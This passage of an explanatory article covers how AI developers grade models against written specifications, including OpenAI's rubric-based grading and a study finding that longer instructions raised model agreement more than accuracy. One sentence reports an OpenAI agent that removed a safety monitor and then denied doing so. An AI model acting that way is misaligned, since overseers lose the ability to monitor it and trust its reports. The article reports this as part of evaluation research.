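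A filter that interprets a policy is convenient, but it has no certified guarantee like erase-and-check's, and its verdict depends on which model interprets the policy. If Claude and Gemini apply the same paragraph differently, a developer who switches from one to the other has in effect changed the rule without editing it.

To grade how well its models follow the Spec, OpenAI uses GPT-5 Thinking with the Spec in its instructions. Each test prompt also has a rubric for marking the answer. To check a rubric, staff write hypothetical answers, have people label them as compliant or non-compliant, and see whether grading with the rubric gives the same labels. When the labels differ, someone reviews the case to find out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

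Comparing with human labels is better than only checking whether several models agree, since models can share a mistake. In March, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec more closely over time, though a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules. The company still acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin, it disclosed in the week before the October update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Clearer wording about delegation would not help with an agent that ignores the rule altogether.

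### What extra rules and examples achieved

When models disagree about a rule, one way to resolve this is to explain the boundary and add examples. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested this on a related task and found that models agreed more often but were still not reliably right.

Four models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Meta, sorted 832 rule conditions from six collections of text into two groups. A fixed check can settle conditions in the first group, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", while those in the second, such as "the disclosure is adequate", need judgment. Rhodes connects this division to Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. They agreed much less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, with kappas between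 0.20 and 0.50 for pairs of models.

Rhodes then gave the same models longer instructions with a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples. The share of conditions on which they disagreed fell by 31 percentage points for the AI Act and 20 for FINRA. The drop supported the objection that vague instructions had caused some of the original disagreement, according to a test Rhodes had set in advance. But the models often agreed on the wrong answer for the 71 conditions that became unanimous.

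| Conditions and method | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Unanimous under the original instructions | 88.8% |
| The 71 newly unanimous, with the longer instructions | 57.7% |
| The same 71, by majority vote under the original instructions | 49.3% |
| The same 71, if one always answered "a fixed check" | 74.6% |

On the same 71 conditions, the longer instructions raised accuracy from 49.3 to 57.7 per cent, though always giving the more common answer would have scored higher. This is a fairer comparison than 88.8 against 57.7 per cent, which exaggerates the problem because the models already agreed on the easier conditions. In 29 of the 30 mistakes, the models said that a condition needed judgment when a fixed check could settle it. The longer instructions seem to have made the models more cautious about fixed checks without making them much better at recognising when one would work.

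The choice of examples mattered too. Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct and changed nothing else. The models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions, and were correct on 75.9 per cent of them. On 73 rules from an AI agent that handles credit, the longer instructions left disagreement unchanged at 33 per cent.

The study has several weaknesses. A language model supplied the "correct" answers for the regulatory text, so some of the 30 mistakes may not be mistakes. The 57.7 per cent figure is based on only 71 conditions and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 68 per cent. The four models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, although the disagreement remained when Rhodes later added a newer reasoning model. The models also only classified each condition, whereas a chatbot following the Model Spec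 must apply conditions to cases.

The result suggests that a developer should try several sets of new examples before choosing one, and should not judge them by whether they make models agree. It does not show that OpenAI's worked examples fail, but it gives some weight to Mowshowitz's complaint. If two correct sets of examples can lead to such different results, adding examples with obvious answers may do little for the hard cases.

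Neither Rhodes nor Zhang and colleagues tested counterfactual wording itself. Rhodes changed the boundary rules and examples together, and Zhang and colleagues did not change the Spec's text. A direct test would give several models the same rule with and without a counterfactual clause and compare their answers with people's. The publisher could write 200 questions about its detective novel, half of which would give away the murderer if answered, and have readers who know the book label them. It could then run all three drafts and count the spoilers that got through and the harmless questions the chatbot refused. To learn whether the wording or the model made the difference, it would have to repeat the test with more than one model, and with questions nobody had seen when writing the drafts.
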